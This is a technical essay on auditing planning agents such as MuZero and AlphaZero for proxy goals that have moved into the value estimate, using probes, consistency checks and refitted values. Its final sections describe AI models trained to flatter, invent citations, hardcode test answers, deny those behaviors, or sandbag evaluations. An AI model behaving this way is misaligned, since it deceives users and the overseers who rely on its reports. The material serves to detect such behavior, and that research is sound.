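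Suppose a maze agent's latent state has only two numbers. The first, $z_1$, is 1 when the agent holds a key, and the second, $z_2$, is 1 when it holds a key that can still open a chest. The value head outputs $0.9\,z_2$, so a useless key doesn't change its output. In training, every key opens a chest, so the latent state is always (0, 0) or (1, 1). The probe $0.5\,z_1 + 0.5\,z_2$ then detects every key, but its perfect score doesn't show that the value head depends only on $z_2$.

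To test whether the agent uses a feature, the auditor can change the latent state and watch the value head's output or the agent's action. A common method is to add the probe's weights to the latent state. In this example, that turns (0, 0) into (0.5, 0.5) and raises the value from 0 to 0.45. The auditor might conclude that the agent values keys for themselves, although the whole effect came through $z_2$.

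The mistake comes from the probe's training data. If the auditor adds situations with a useless key, where the latent state is (1, 0), the only linear probe that fits every case exactly is $z_1$. Adding that probe's weights to the latent state leaves the value at 0. Interventions therefore also need examples that separate the feature from whatever usually accompanies it.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

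AlphaZero, the predecessor of MuZero, learned chess by playing against itself and searches using the real rules. Its only reward is the result of the game, so inspecting the reward shows almost nothing about which positions it prefers along the way. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2022) compared how the policy prior divided its probability between Black's two main replies in the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening, across four training runs that differed only in their random seed.

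| Training run | Knight to f6 | Pawn to a6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% |

Many players today consider the two replies equally good, but each run developed a strong preference for one of them, and an auditor who knew only the reward could not have predicted which one.

The policy prior and the value head share a network of 20 blocks of layers. McGrath and colleagues probed this network for human chess concepts. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position, such as 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They wrote 116 concepts themselves and took others from the scoring function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. For each concept, they fitted a separate probe to every block at many stages of training. They fitted the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and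 tested them on about 30,000 others. As controls, they also fitted probes to the raw board, to an untrained network and to random labels.

Many concepts were hard to extract for about the first 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, probe accuracy rose quickly across the network's first ten or so blocks and then leveled off. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), a longer early version of the study, reports that probes eventually explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's total score.

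These results show what the network encodes, but not what raises or lowers its value estimate. To study that, McGrath and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the value head's output from the concepts:

$$\hat v = \tanh(w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + \dots + w_J c_J + b)$$

Each $c_j$ is the number that a concept assigns to the position, each $w_j$ is a fitted weight and $b$ is a constant. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, the range of the value head. When the concepts were only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, after about 128,000 steps the weights approached the conventional chess piece values.

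A second version used six broader scores from Stockfish. Material and space had weights clearly different from zero after 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility had such weights only after 8,000 steps and became much more important from 32,000 steps. The main text gives these weights but no figure for how closely the formula matches the value head, so it doesn't show how much of the value estimate the six scores explain.

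The weight for imbalance, a score for the mix of pieces on each side, stayed near zero. A probe could decode imbalance from early blocks but not from the last block, which feeds the value head. A feature can therefore be easy to decode in one part of a network but have little direct effect on the output.

The agent's play changed along with the weights. The version from 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the one from 16,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, reviewed the games before seeing the other results and judged that the earlier version had only a crude understanding of material. These changes in play support the formula, but many other things in the network changed over the same period.

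A large weight for material is also not a sign of goal migration, because extra pieces usually help to win. In human games, the side with more material usually has the better winning chances, so the formula can't show whether AlphaZero would still value an extra piece in a position where that piece was useless.

In 12 of the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off, it overestimated White's position, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. McGrath and colleagues suggest that this is because Stockfish keeps searching until a series of captures is over, while AlphaZero may stop in the middle, so its network has to anticipate the next capture. What a value head learns thus depends partly on what the search leaves out.

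None of these experiments changed the network's internal state. McGrath and colleagues explain why that is difficult in chess. If a queen stands between its king and an attacking piece, moving the queen to safety exposes the king to check, so editing the board changes two concepts at once. Editing the activations directly avoids this problem but can produce a state that never occurs in normal play, and the network's response to that state may be meaningless.

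### Changing an agent's plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid with walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays this game without an explicit world model or search. The agent is a recurrent network, which keeps a memory from one step to the next, and it runs its layers three times before each move. Reward shaped its weights during training, but it has no reward head to inspect when it acts.

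The researchers looked for two features of each square: the direction from which the agent would next enter it, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either feature was labeled "never" if the event would not happen. A probe that used only the 32 numbers a layer stores for that square was far more accurate than one that used the raw board. The decoded directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the decoded plan became a better predictor of its later actions.

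The researchers then built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. To make the agent take the long route, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's representations of squares on the short route, and the weights for the desired direction to those at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of a similar size.

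| Layer | Walking route, probe | Walking route, random | Box route, probe | Box route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors often had a success rate of about 30%, probably because disturbing the short route sometimes leaves the long one as the best option. Their results also varied widely, with a standard deviation above 30 percentage points for the walking routes. The evidence is therefore strongest in the third layer, where the gap was largest, and weakest for box routes in the first.

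The successful interventions changed the agent's route but not where the boxes ended up, since the agent still solved the level. The same plan would fit several aims. The agent may push boxes onto targets because this earned reward, because it favors squares that look like targets, or because solving the level ends the episode. In ordinary levels, all three aims lead to the same pushes, so an auditor would again need levels where they lead to different ones.

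In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out how an agent of the same design builds its plan. The network stores its memory in 96 channels, each with one number per square. They classified 59 as path channels, which represent future movements of the agent or a box. For example, a high number in a "right" channel means the agent will push a box right from that square.

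The plan starts as short path segments next to the boxes, the agent and the targets. Small filters, which the researchers call plan extension kernels, then lengthen each segment one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The filters for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path turns mainly when it can't continue straight. At a wall or other obstacle, the network puts a negative number in the channel. The same filters carry the negative value back along the path and erase the path's last few steps, which lets another route develop. When two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

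To test the classification, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what channels had stored from the previous step. Doing this to all 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the share by 41.3%.

The researchers also edited the channels to make the agent choose a different move, using 10,000 recorded steps. Editing the box-movement channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits based on probes. Editing the agent-movement channels worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for probe-based edits. The test included steps when the agent was pushing a box, and the agent-movement channels don't affect its choice on those steps. In another test, strengthening the plan extension kernels by a factor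 of 1.4 let the agent solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

The closest thing to a goal in this mechanism is the set of objects from which paths grow backward. An auditor could add an object that merely looks like a target and check whether a path starts there. If one did, it would reveal a possible proxy before the agent moved, without any reward readout. An agent could also keep planning this way after its explicit search was removed, so the good scores of Hamrick and colleagues' MuZero agents without search don't prove that those agents had stopped looking ahead.

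### How far to trust a simulated state

Unlike the Sokoban agent, which plans from the real board, MuZero searches through simulated states, where a probe that works on real situations may fail. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil et al., 2021) examined this problem on Mountain Car, the task with the underpowered car, using a latent state of only four numbers.

The encoder had learned much of the layout of the car's positions and speeds, although its only training targets were reward, value and policy. It placed situations with similar values close together and separated others that looked alike but were many steps apart. The researchers then traced one successful drive twice, once by encoding every real observation and once by encoding only the first observation and simulating the rest with the same actions. The two paths ran through completely different regions of the latent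 space, as they did repeatedly in other runs. MuZero's standard training does not require the paths to match.

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) turned MuZero's simulated states back into pictures in five games. In Go and Gomoku (a five-in-a-row game), the pictures stayed accurate for several simulated steps but were blurry by step 20. In Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, small moving objects blurred or disappeared much sooner, and the simulated path stayed close to the real one for only about five steps. MuZero had also simulated only five steps ahead during training.

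The decoder was trained together with the agent, so it could influence what the latent states contained. An auditor of a finished agent would have to fit a decoder afterward, as Ye and colleagues did with EfficientZero, and might get worse pictures. If an object is missing from a decoded picture, that is weak evidence that the agent has lost track of it. The decoder could not show the ball in Breakout even from real screens, but the agent still scored about 359 points, close to the 383 of an agent trained without a decoder.

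A search tree from Gomoku contained impossible boards, including one with a stone placed on an occupied point and others where play continued after a win. The pictures of these boards were blurry, but the value head still gave the correct winner for about ten simulated steps past the end of the game. A value estimate can therefore be correct even when the state it is based on doesn't match any possible board.

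Guei and colleagues also studied why MuZero plays well despite these errors. In Go, the value head overrated some simulated states and underrated others, so averaging over many states canceled much of the error. In Pong, the errors stayed within limits but mostly went in the same direction, so averaging made little difference. This matters for goal migration because a value head that consistently overrates keys also errs in one direction, and averaging over more states with keys would not correct it. As in the earlier search experiments, very large searches lowered scores in some Atari games but not in the board games.

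Newer agents have similar problems. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on three simple tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, and reaching a target with an arm. LeWM learns to predict latent states without using reward. The researchers measured how well the latent state predicted after $H$ steps matched the one encoded from the actual observation at that step. A perfect model would score 100% at every $H$.

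DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards while scoring very low on this measure, even for predictions only a few steps ahead. On the cart task, all three agents' predictions from images went wrong within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the policy and value networks may contain predictive information that makes up for the faulty model. If so, the simulated states that an auditor would inspect leave out some of what the agent expects to happen.

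Their probes of current latent states did much better. Position errors were mostly 0 to 7% of those of a control probe trained on shuffled labels, and speed errors were 3 to 22%. But this is little reassurance, because in a further experiment, when the researchers gave a planner a perfect encoding but added noise to its simulated transitions, the probes remained perfect while the predictions and the reward got worse. An auditor should therefore check both the probe and the reward head against the real environment at each depth the search uses.

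*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) argues that testing whether a world model helps an agent act is a stronger test than probing. This is reasonable for judging the model's usefulness. But the results for DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 show that an agent can act well even when its simulated states are inaccurate, so good performance is poor evidence that an auditor can read the agent's expectations from those states.

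These tests concern the agent's knowledge of its surroundings, not its goals. *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) examines value more directly. It decodes 50-step simulations by a DreamerV2 agent that searches for food, and colors groups of latent states by their estimated value. Such a map shows which states the critic rates highly, but an auditor needs a further test to find out which features of those states cause the high ratings.

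### What probes add to the value head's number

Probes can help explain what moves the value head's output. McGrath and colleagues' formula does this across many positions, much as Hilton and colleagues divided CoinRun value estimates among objects on the screen. An auditor can also do it for a single state $z$ by adding a probe's weights $w$ and measuring the change:

$$\hat v(z + w) - \hat v(z)$$

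Suppose an auditor adds "key in hand" to the network's internal state in a maze where every chest is already open, and the value head's estimate rises by 0.10. The key should be worthless there, so the value head appears to value the key itself, if the probe distinguishes keys from chests. The auditor then has to rerun the search with the edited state to see whether the agent's action changes, because a bonus shared by all the plans would hardly affect their ranking.

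This works only for features that the auditor thinks of testing. McGrath and colleagues also used a method that finds recurring patterns of activity without a list of concepts, but it left most of the patterns in the later blocks unexplained. In the much smaller Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel by hand and still could not label 21 of the 96. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) searches AlphaZero for concepts that human players don't have. A proxy could be one of these concepts, and the auditor would then have to work out what it responds to before designing a situation that separates it from reward.

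## How to test whether goals have moved into the value estimate

An auditor can see that a key is worthless in a maze where every chest is already open. Most situations are less clear, so the auditor needs an estimate of a state's value that doesn't come from the value head. The auditor can compute one from the agent's reward head and dynamics function.

An auditor could check whether the value head is consistent with these two parts, compute a new value from them, or run the planner with the new value in place of the old one. Researchers have tried the first, though for a different purpose. The other two are proposals based on results from related problems, and no one seems to have used them to look for migrated goals in a trained planner.

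### How a proxy's value spreads and survives

With bootstrapping, the target for the square just before a key is zero reward plus the discounted estimate for holding the key. That square's estimate is then used to set the target for the square before it, and so on back along the path. The value of every square on the way to a key therefore depends on the estimate for holding one, whether that estimate reflects the chest or the key itself. These values are correct as long as a chest follows every key.

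In a new maze with a leftover key, the value head extrapolates from training. Once training has ended, the missing reward can't correct its output. Even during training, a correction would have to propagate back along the path one target at a time.

In *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*, Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018) studied how far bootstrapping can spread a wrong value. In one experiment, a simulated agent moved at random in two separate rooms, and only the lower room contained a reward. Every position in the upper room was therefore worth zero. The value network received only the agent's coordinates, which are almost the same on either side of the wall between the rooms. It learned from 100 walks of up to 2,000 steps. To get the true values, the researchers averaged the returns from 1,000 simulated walks starting at each point of a grid.

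A network fitted to observed returns made errors only close to the wall. When trained with bootstrapping, the network also overrated positions much further into the upper room.

Penedones and colleagues then derived the effect for a chain of states numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, none of which gives a reward. The agent moves up the chain with probability $p$, which is less than one half, and otherwise moves down. If the network is stuck with a wrong value $\alpha$ at state 0, bootstrapping settles on

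$$\hat v(s) = \alpha\, q^{\,s}, \qquad q = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-4p(1-p)\gamma^2}}{2p\gamma}$$

The error shrinks by the factor $q$ with each step away from state 0, and $q$ approaches 1 as the discount factor approaches 1. With $p = 0.4$, a state ten steps away has 4.5% of the error at state 0 if the discount factor is 0.9, and 64% if it is 0.99. The error therefore spreads furthest in agents that plan for the distant future.

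The original error in these rooms arose because the network could not represent a sharp boundary. In goal migration, the error arises because training never separated the key from the chest, but bootstrapping would spread it to earlier states in the same way.

### Comparing the value head with the agent's own model

A value head that is correct should agree with the model about what comes next. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, turned this into a measurement. They simulate $k$ steps from a state $s$, with actions sampled from the agent's policy, and compute the $k$-step estimate

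$$\hat v^{(k)}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma^{\,i-1}\hat r_i + \gamma^{k}\,\hat v(s_k)$$

This estimate has the same form as the score of a simulated plan, and for $k = 0$ it is the value head's output. If the model and the value head are both correct, every $k$ gives the same estimate on average. Model-value inconsistency is how much these estimates differ, and Filos and colleagues usually measure it as the estimates' standard deviation.

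They measured it as follows.

1. Collect states from the training levels and from levels the agent has never seen.
2. Simulate five steps from each state, and record the predicted reward and the value head's output at every step.
3. Compute the estimates for $k$ from 1 to 5 and take their standard deviation.
4. Compare the average spread in the two sets of levels.

This test requires observations but no measured rewards. For 10,000 states, the model must compute 50,000 simulated steps, about as many as MuZero computes when making 1,000 decisions in Atari games.

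The main experiment used Muesli, a DeepMind agent that learns the same kind of model as MuZero but looks only one step ahead to improve its policy. Filos and colleagues trained it for 100 million frames on each of five games from Procgen, a suite of games with procedurally generated levels, and repeated each run with three random seeds. The spread was low on training levels, regardless of how many there were. On unseen levels the spread was higher, but it fell and the agent's scores rose as the number of training levels increased.

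The researchers had added fixed random networks to Muesli's value and reward heads to make predictions more varied in unvisited states. An agent without them might show a weaker signal. The result dates from 2022, and no one seems to have published a replication on a planner from 2025 or 2026.

Filos and colleagues designed the measure to detect what an agent doesn't know, and they used it for exploration, among other things. On a walking task that gave no reward for slow or stooped walking, a Dreamer agent scored 570 out of 1,000. Planning with the average of the $k$-step estimates raised the score to 690, and a bonus for high spread raised it to 1,000.

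An agent with a migrated goal may not be uncertain. Reward may have followed holding a key in thousands of training mazes, and the agent's model and value head may both predict that it will. High spread also doesn't show whether the model or the value head is wrong, since an error in either can cause it.

### Why the corridor passes a five-step test

In the corridor with the moved coin, the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent starts eight steps from the right wall. The value head wrongly treats the wall as the reward's location. Simulating the agent's walk to the wall gives the following estimates for the starting square.

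| Steps simulated | Where the simulation ends | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | between the start and the square next to the wall | 4.78 |
| 8 | at the wall | 4.30 |
| 20 | still waiting at the wall | 1.22 |

The spread over one to five steps is exactly zero, even though the agent is walking away from the coin. Each further step brings the agent closer to the wall, which raises the value head's output by as much as the discount reduces it. Training produced this pattern because it was correct when the coin lay at the wall.

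The estimate drops only once the simulation reaches the wall and the reward head predicts no reward there. If the value head's output at the wall were 11.1 instead of 10, even the eight-step estimate would be 4.78.

An auditor can make the test more sensitive by starting from the states where the value head's output is highest, rather than simulating 20 steps from every state. Three steps from the wall, the estimates for one to five steps are 8.10, 8.10, 7.29, 6.56 and 5.90, with a standard deviation of 0.86.

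The auditor can also simulate plans that the agent would not choose. For a plan that walks left from the start, the estimate is 0.90 after one step, 0.48 after seven, and 4.78 after eight, when the reward head detects the coin. Low estimates alone would be normal for a bad plan, but the sudden rise shows that the value head did not account for a reward that the agent's own reward head detects.

### When agreement is what training aimed for

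Some agents would pass the spread test partly because of how they learn. As Filos and colleagues point out, Dreamer learns its value head only from simulated futures, so its training reduces the disagreement that the test measures. The exploration result shows that some disagreement remains in unfamiliar states, but low spread is still weaker evidence in a Dreamer agent than in MuZero, whose value targets include observed rewards.

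In *Self-Consistent Models and Values*, Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021) trained the model and the value head to agree with each other. The most successful version simulates several steps and computes a target from the predicted reward and the next state's value. It holds this target fixed and adjusts the value of the earlier simulated state toward it. Because the dynamics function produced that state, the update changes the dynamics function as well as the value head, but it never changes the reward head.

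Adding this training to Muesli sped up learning in five of six environments (Sokoban and five Atari games). Another version, which adjusted both sides of the equation at once, performed badly. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model and the value head had come to agree trivially, for example by predicting zero reward and zero value everywhere. They stress that agreement is not enough, and they always combine training for agreement with training on real experience.

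Self-consistency training is a problem for an auditor because it lowers the spread without necessarily making the value right. It can also change the dynamics function to fit a wrong value, for instance by making the model predict an unopened chest wherever there is a key. Farquhar and colleagues didn't test for this, but they warn that some bad initial values could reinforce themselves. They also found that noise in the initial reward model did more damage with self-consistency training than with a method that updates only the value, because the error could spread into the dynamics function.

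### Consistent errors are the hardest to see

The Bellman error is the gap between a state's value and the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It is the one-step form of model-value inconsistency, measured with real transitions instead of simulated ones. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, examined how well it reveals a wrong value. If $\Delta(s)$ is the error in a state's value and $s'$ is the next state, then the Bellman error without randomness is

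$$\epsilon(s) = \Delta(s) - \gamma\,\Delta(s')$$

Suppose the discount factor is 0.99. A value function that overrates every state by 1 has a Bellman error of only 0.01. If each state's error is instead +1 or −1 at random, the average size of the Bellman error is about 1. The Bellman error is therefore least sensitive to errors that have the same sign along a path, and we should expect such errors from a goal that has moved into the value estimate.

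Missing transitions are worse. Fujimoto and colleagues describe two states with no reward anywhere, where the data include only the step from the first to the second. If the first has a value of $C$ and the second a value of $C/\gamma$, the Bellman error is zero on all the data, although both values should be zero. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $C = 9$, the values are 9 and 10. The value head in the corridor also outputs 9 for the square two steps from the wall and 10 for the square one step from it. Its training data didn't include a step into the wall when no coin was there.

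Fujimoto and colleagues also compared two ways of computing the value of a fixed policy from recorded data. Bellman residual minimization trains the network to minimize the Bellman error. Fitted Q-evaluation computes targets with a frozen copy of the network, trains the network to match them, then updates the copy and repeats. The results below come from simulated bodies and recordings with a little random movement. The value errors are percentages of the average true value.

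| Task | Residual minimization: Bellman error | Residual minimization: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.02 | 36% | 1,376 | 13% |
| Ant | 5.36 | 81% | 838 | 11% |
| Humanoid | 0.53 | 69% | 138 | 3% |

In every row, the value function with the smaller Bellman error was less accurate. An auditor therefore shouldn't rely on a small Bellman error to accept a value head or to choose between two new value estimates. Fitted Q-evaluation is a better way to compute a new estimate.

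### Computing the value again from the reward head

With enough simulated steps, the $k$-step estimate hardly depends on the old value head, but simulating that far from every state takes a lot of compute and lets model errors accumulate. An auditor could instead train a new value network, the refitted value $\tilde v$, using only the frozen reward head and a dynamics model. The procedure below is a proposal.

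1. Freeze the encoder, the reward head and the dynamics function. Use the discount factor from training, and decide whose future behavior the new value should assume.
2. Collect starting states from the whole test environment, including places the agent avoids, and simulate every available action from each.
3. Train a new network by fitted Q-evaluation, starting from fresh weights. Each target is the predicted reward plus the discounted output of the frozen copy.
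4. Check the new network on ordinary training levels, where it should agree with both the old value head and the returns the agent actually earned.
5. On new levels, score the available actions with each value and count how often the highest-scoring action differs.
6. Subtract the refitted value from the old one and regress the difference on features that could be proxies. Test the fit on levels left out of the regression.

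Broad coverage matters in the second step because a value can stay out of date wherever it isn't recomputed, as Wan and colleagues found with their simple planners.

Starting from fresh weights matters when the data leave out transitions. Suppose the auditor evaluates the agent's walk to the wall, but the data omit the final step. If the new network starts as a copy of the old value head, its estimates already match every target along the way, so training doesn't change them. A table of values that started at zero would stay at zero, which is correct for a walk that never reaches the coin.

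For 20,000 starting states and five actions, the model computes 100,000 simulated steps, as many as in 2,000 Atari decisions. Because the model is frozen, the auditor can store these steps. Most of the remaining computation is in the training rounds. If every state is updated exactly, each round multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor. Reducing the error to a hundredth of its original size takes 44 rounds at a discount factor of 0.9 and about 1,530 at 0.997. This bound isn't guaranteed for a neural network, because it also has to generalize to states outside its data.

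The corridor is small enough to calculate exactly. The refitted value here assumes the shortest path to the coin.

| Position | Old value head | Refitted value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the coin | 1 | 10 | −9 |
| 3 steps left of the start | 1 | 6.56 | −5.56 |
| Start | 4.78 | 4.78 | 0 |
| 3 steps right of the start | 6.56 | 3.49 | +3.07 |
| At the wall | 10 | 2.06 | +7.94 |

At the start, the old value is right only by coincidence, because the wall and the coin are equally far away. An auditor who checked only that square would miss the error, but comparing actions reveals it. The old value gives a step to the right the higher score (4.78, against 0.90 for the left), while the refitted value gives the higher score to the left (4.78, against 3.87 for the right).

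To find the cause of the difference, the auditor can fit

$$\hat v(s) - \tilde v(s) = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{wall}}\, f_{\text{wall}}(s) + \beta_{\text{coin}}\, f_{\text{coin}}(s) + \text{error}$$

where each feature $f$ is 0.9 raised to the power of the distance minus one. On the start square and the seven squares between it and the wall, the fit is exact, with a coefficient of +10 for the wall and −10 for the coin. The value head credits the wall with a reward of 10 that the reward head does not predict, and it leaves out the 10 for the coin. If the value head were correct, both coefficients would be zero.

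A single corridor is not enough for a real regression, because the distances to the wall and the coin always add up to 16, so other combinations of features could fit almost as well. The auditor needs levels in which the coin and the wall move independently. If the listed features explain little of the difference, the value head may have random errors, or it may respond to something the auditor has not thought of.

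### Running the planner with the refitted value

A difference between two value functions matters only if it changes what the agent does. The next proposed test replaces only the value head during the search.

1. Take about 1,000 new situations, run the agent's normal search in each, and record the chosen action and the visit counts.
2. Run the same searches with the refitted value, keeping the reward head, dynamics function, policy prior and random numbers the same.
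3. Repeat the searches with a second refitted value that started from different random weights.
4. Count how many choices differ between the old value and each refitted one, and how many differ between the two refitted ones.
5. Add the regression terms back to the refitted value one at a time, and count how many of the original choices return.
6. Let the old and new versions play some levels to the end, and record where they go and what reward they earn.

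At 50 simulations per search, the first three steps take as much computation as 3,000 ordinary decisions. The last step also needs access to the environment.

Comparing the second refitted value with the first shows how many choices change because of refitting alone. If the swap changes 18% of the choices and the two refitted values disagree on 4%, refitting noise is unlikely to explain most of the changes. If both figures are about 18%, refitting noise could explain all of the changes, so the test is inconclusive.

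In the corridor with a horizon of 3, the swap makes the agent turn left, towards the coin. Restoring only the wall term produces a tie, and the agent reliably turns right again only when the coin term is restored too.

Adding terms back is the most specific part of the test. A changed choice shows that the old value head mattered, but random errors could have caused the change. If restoring the term for keys alone brings back most of the original choices in levels the regression never used, a preference for keys is a much better explanation than random errors.

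An auditor can reduce the work by first using the search log to find decisions in which the value head outweighed predicted reward, since the swap is most likely to change the agent's choice there. Those decisions are not a representative sample, so the auditor still needs randomly selected situations to estimate the overall share of changed choices.

### False alarms and misses

Each procedure can wrongly indicate that a goal has moved into the value estimate, or miss one that has. The table lists the causes of these errors, each with a further test that could reveal it.

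| Problem | Result | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| The value head is ignorant of unfamiliar states | false alarm | see whether one feature predicts the errors in levels left out of the regression |
| The dynamics function is wrong | false alarm | run the same plans in the real environment and add up the actual rewards |
| The two values assume different behavior | false alarm | refit once for the agent's own policy and once for the best policy |
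| The two values use different discount factors | false alarm | refit with the training discount and compare on training levels |
| The reward head and dynamics function share the value head's error | miss | use observed rewards and a separately trained dynamics model |
| The proxy and the goal never separate in the test states | miss | build or search for levels that separate them |
| Only the policy prior contains the preference | miss | change the prior and rerun the search |

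Ignorance is the hardest false alarm to rule out, because a network's errors in unfamiliar states are rarely purely random. An auditor who tries 50 features will probably find one that fits those errors by chance. Retraining the agent from several random seeds would help, since accidental errors should vary between copies, while a proxy favored by the training levels should recur. But retraining takes a lot of compute, and it provides more evidence about the training setup than about the one agent under audit.

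A sound value head can look faulty when compared with a value refitted for a different behavior. Even if TD-MPC2's value head correctly estimated what its policy prior would earn, a value refitted for the best possible behavior would exceed it almost everywhere. In the corridor, the value head overrates the wall under either behavior, by 7.94 if the agent later heads for the coin and by 10 if it keeps waiting at the wall.

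A small change in the discount factor has a large effect on distant rewards. A reward 100 steps away is discounted to 74% of its value at 0.997 and 37% at 0.99. If an auditor refitted the value head at 0.99, the old one would appear to overrate everything far from a reward, and the auditor might use a regression to attribute this to some feature of distant places.

The refit and the swap both fail when the dynamics function and the value head share an error. If the dynamics function predicts a full chest beside every key, the refitted value for keys will be high and will agree with the old value head. Such shared errors are a realistic risk for MuZero-style agents even without self-consistency training, because errors in predicted value help train their dynamics function. Penedones and colleagues avoid the learned model by averaging many real runs from each state. This method needs a simulator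 that can start from any state, and the runs must follow a stated policy.

If every key in a test level still opens a chest, the difference between the old and refitted values will be close to zero whether or not the agent's goals have moved into the value estimate. The auditor can search for levels where the old and refitted values disagree most, but this search also finds places where the model is least accurate, so the auditor needs to check each level in the real environment.

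The CoinRun agents that went through the wall show that a policy can pursue something its value head doesn't favor. If a planner used such a policy as its search prior, the value head could pass every test while the search hardly considered any plan the prior didn't favor. The auditor can check for this by changing the prior, either for all actions at once or for one neglected action at a time, or by editing the reward and recomputing the values.

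### Testing the tests on agents with a known proxy

The refit and swap procedures have no known error rates. To measure them, researchers would have to plant a proxy in some agents but not others, then have auditors examine all of the agents without knowing which ones have it. No such study seems to exist for planning agents with separate reward and value heads, but recent work on language models offers a template.

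*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) trained 56 versions of a language model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or inventing citations. It also trained them not to admit to these behaviors. An automated investigator, itself a language model, examined each version 16 times with each set of tools. An examination counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten final guesses named the hidden behavior.

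With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which generated many varied text openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Success also depended heavily on the kind of training used to plant the behavior. Averaged over the tools, it ranged from 22.2% for the hardest kind to 51.3% for the easiest. Tools that read the model's internal activations improved results for some kinds of training and worsened them for others. A planner study that used only one way of planting proxies could therefore give misleading results.

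Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator could fail to use good evidence that its tools revealed. In one case, a tool pointed to features for competitive programming problems, but the investigator didn't work out that the model was hardcoding the answers to test cases. An auditor could similarly misread a correct map of value differences, so a planner study should score the tool's output and the auditor's conclusion separately.

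*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) provides rules for a blind test. One team prepared some models that concealed abilities in evaluations and some harmless models that had odd but irrelevant habits. A second team had to tell them apart within a fixed number of working hours. To win, it had to assign at least a 90% probability of concealment to every model that was concealing abilities and at most 50% to every harmless one, and support its positive findings with evidence that a referee found clear. The second team could not reliably separate the two groups, and the harmless habits caused many of its false alarms.

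A study of planners could use the same structure with mazes of keys and chests. The agents would fall into the following groups.

| Agent | What the designers plant | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | nothing | no migration |
| Migrated | value head overrates keys, reward head is correct | migration towards keys |
| Noisy | value errors of similar size with no pattern | no migration |
| Wrong model | dynamics function predicts chests that are not there | no migration |
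| Biased prior | policy prior favors keys, value head is correct | preference outside the value head |
| Paid for keys | environment really rewards keys, and both heads reflect it | no migration |

The designers could plant a migrated goal in two ways. They could train the value head and policy only on mazes where every key opens a chest, while also training the reward head on recordings with leftover keys. The goal would then arise from training, as it might in a real agent, but the extra recordings might also teach the shared encoder to recognize useless keys and so prevent the migration. Or they could take a sound agent and retrain its value head to output the correct value plus a chosen bonus for keys. The regression's result could then be compared with the exact bonus, but a goal planted this way may be too easy to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues raise the same concern about their own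 models, whose narrow training may leave clearer traces than a behavior that develops gradually.

Before the audit, the designers should confirm that the migrated agents walk to useless keys and that the sound ones don't. They would retrain any planner that failed this check or drop it from the study. Taylor and colleagues similarly required each guilty model to perform at least 10 percentage points better on at least one task when given a secret password.

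Four groups of auditors would then get different access to the agents. One would only watch them play, another would see only the reward head, a third would also see the value head, and a fourth could run the refit and the swap. Each auditor would estimate the probability of migration, name the suspected feature and predict the agent's choices in new mazes. Comparing the groups would show how much each readout adds.

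The more agents an auditor tests, the more precise the error rates can be. Taylor and colleagues say their ten models and one investigating team were too few for any statistical guarantee. If an auditor falsely accuses none of ten harmless agents, the true rate of false accusations could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the auditor falsely accuses none of 60, the limit falls to about 5%. Training 60 agents should be feasible in small mazes, since He and colleagues trained 80 MuZero agents for their study of learned models.

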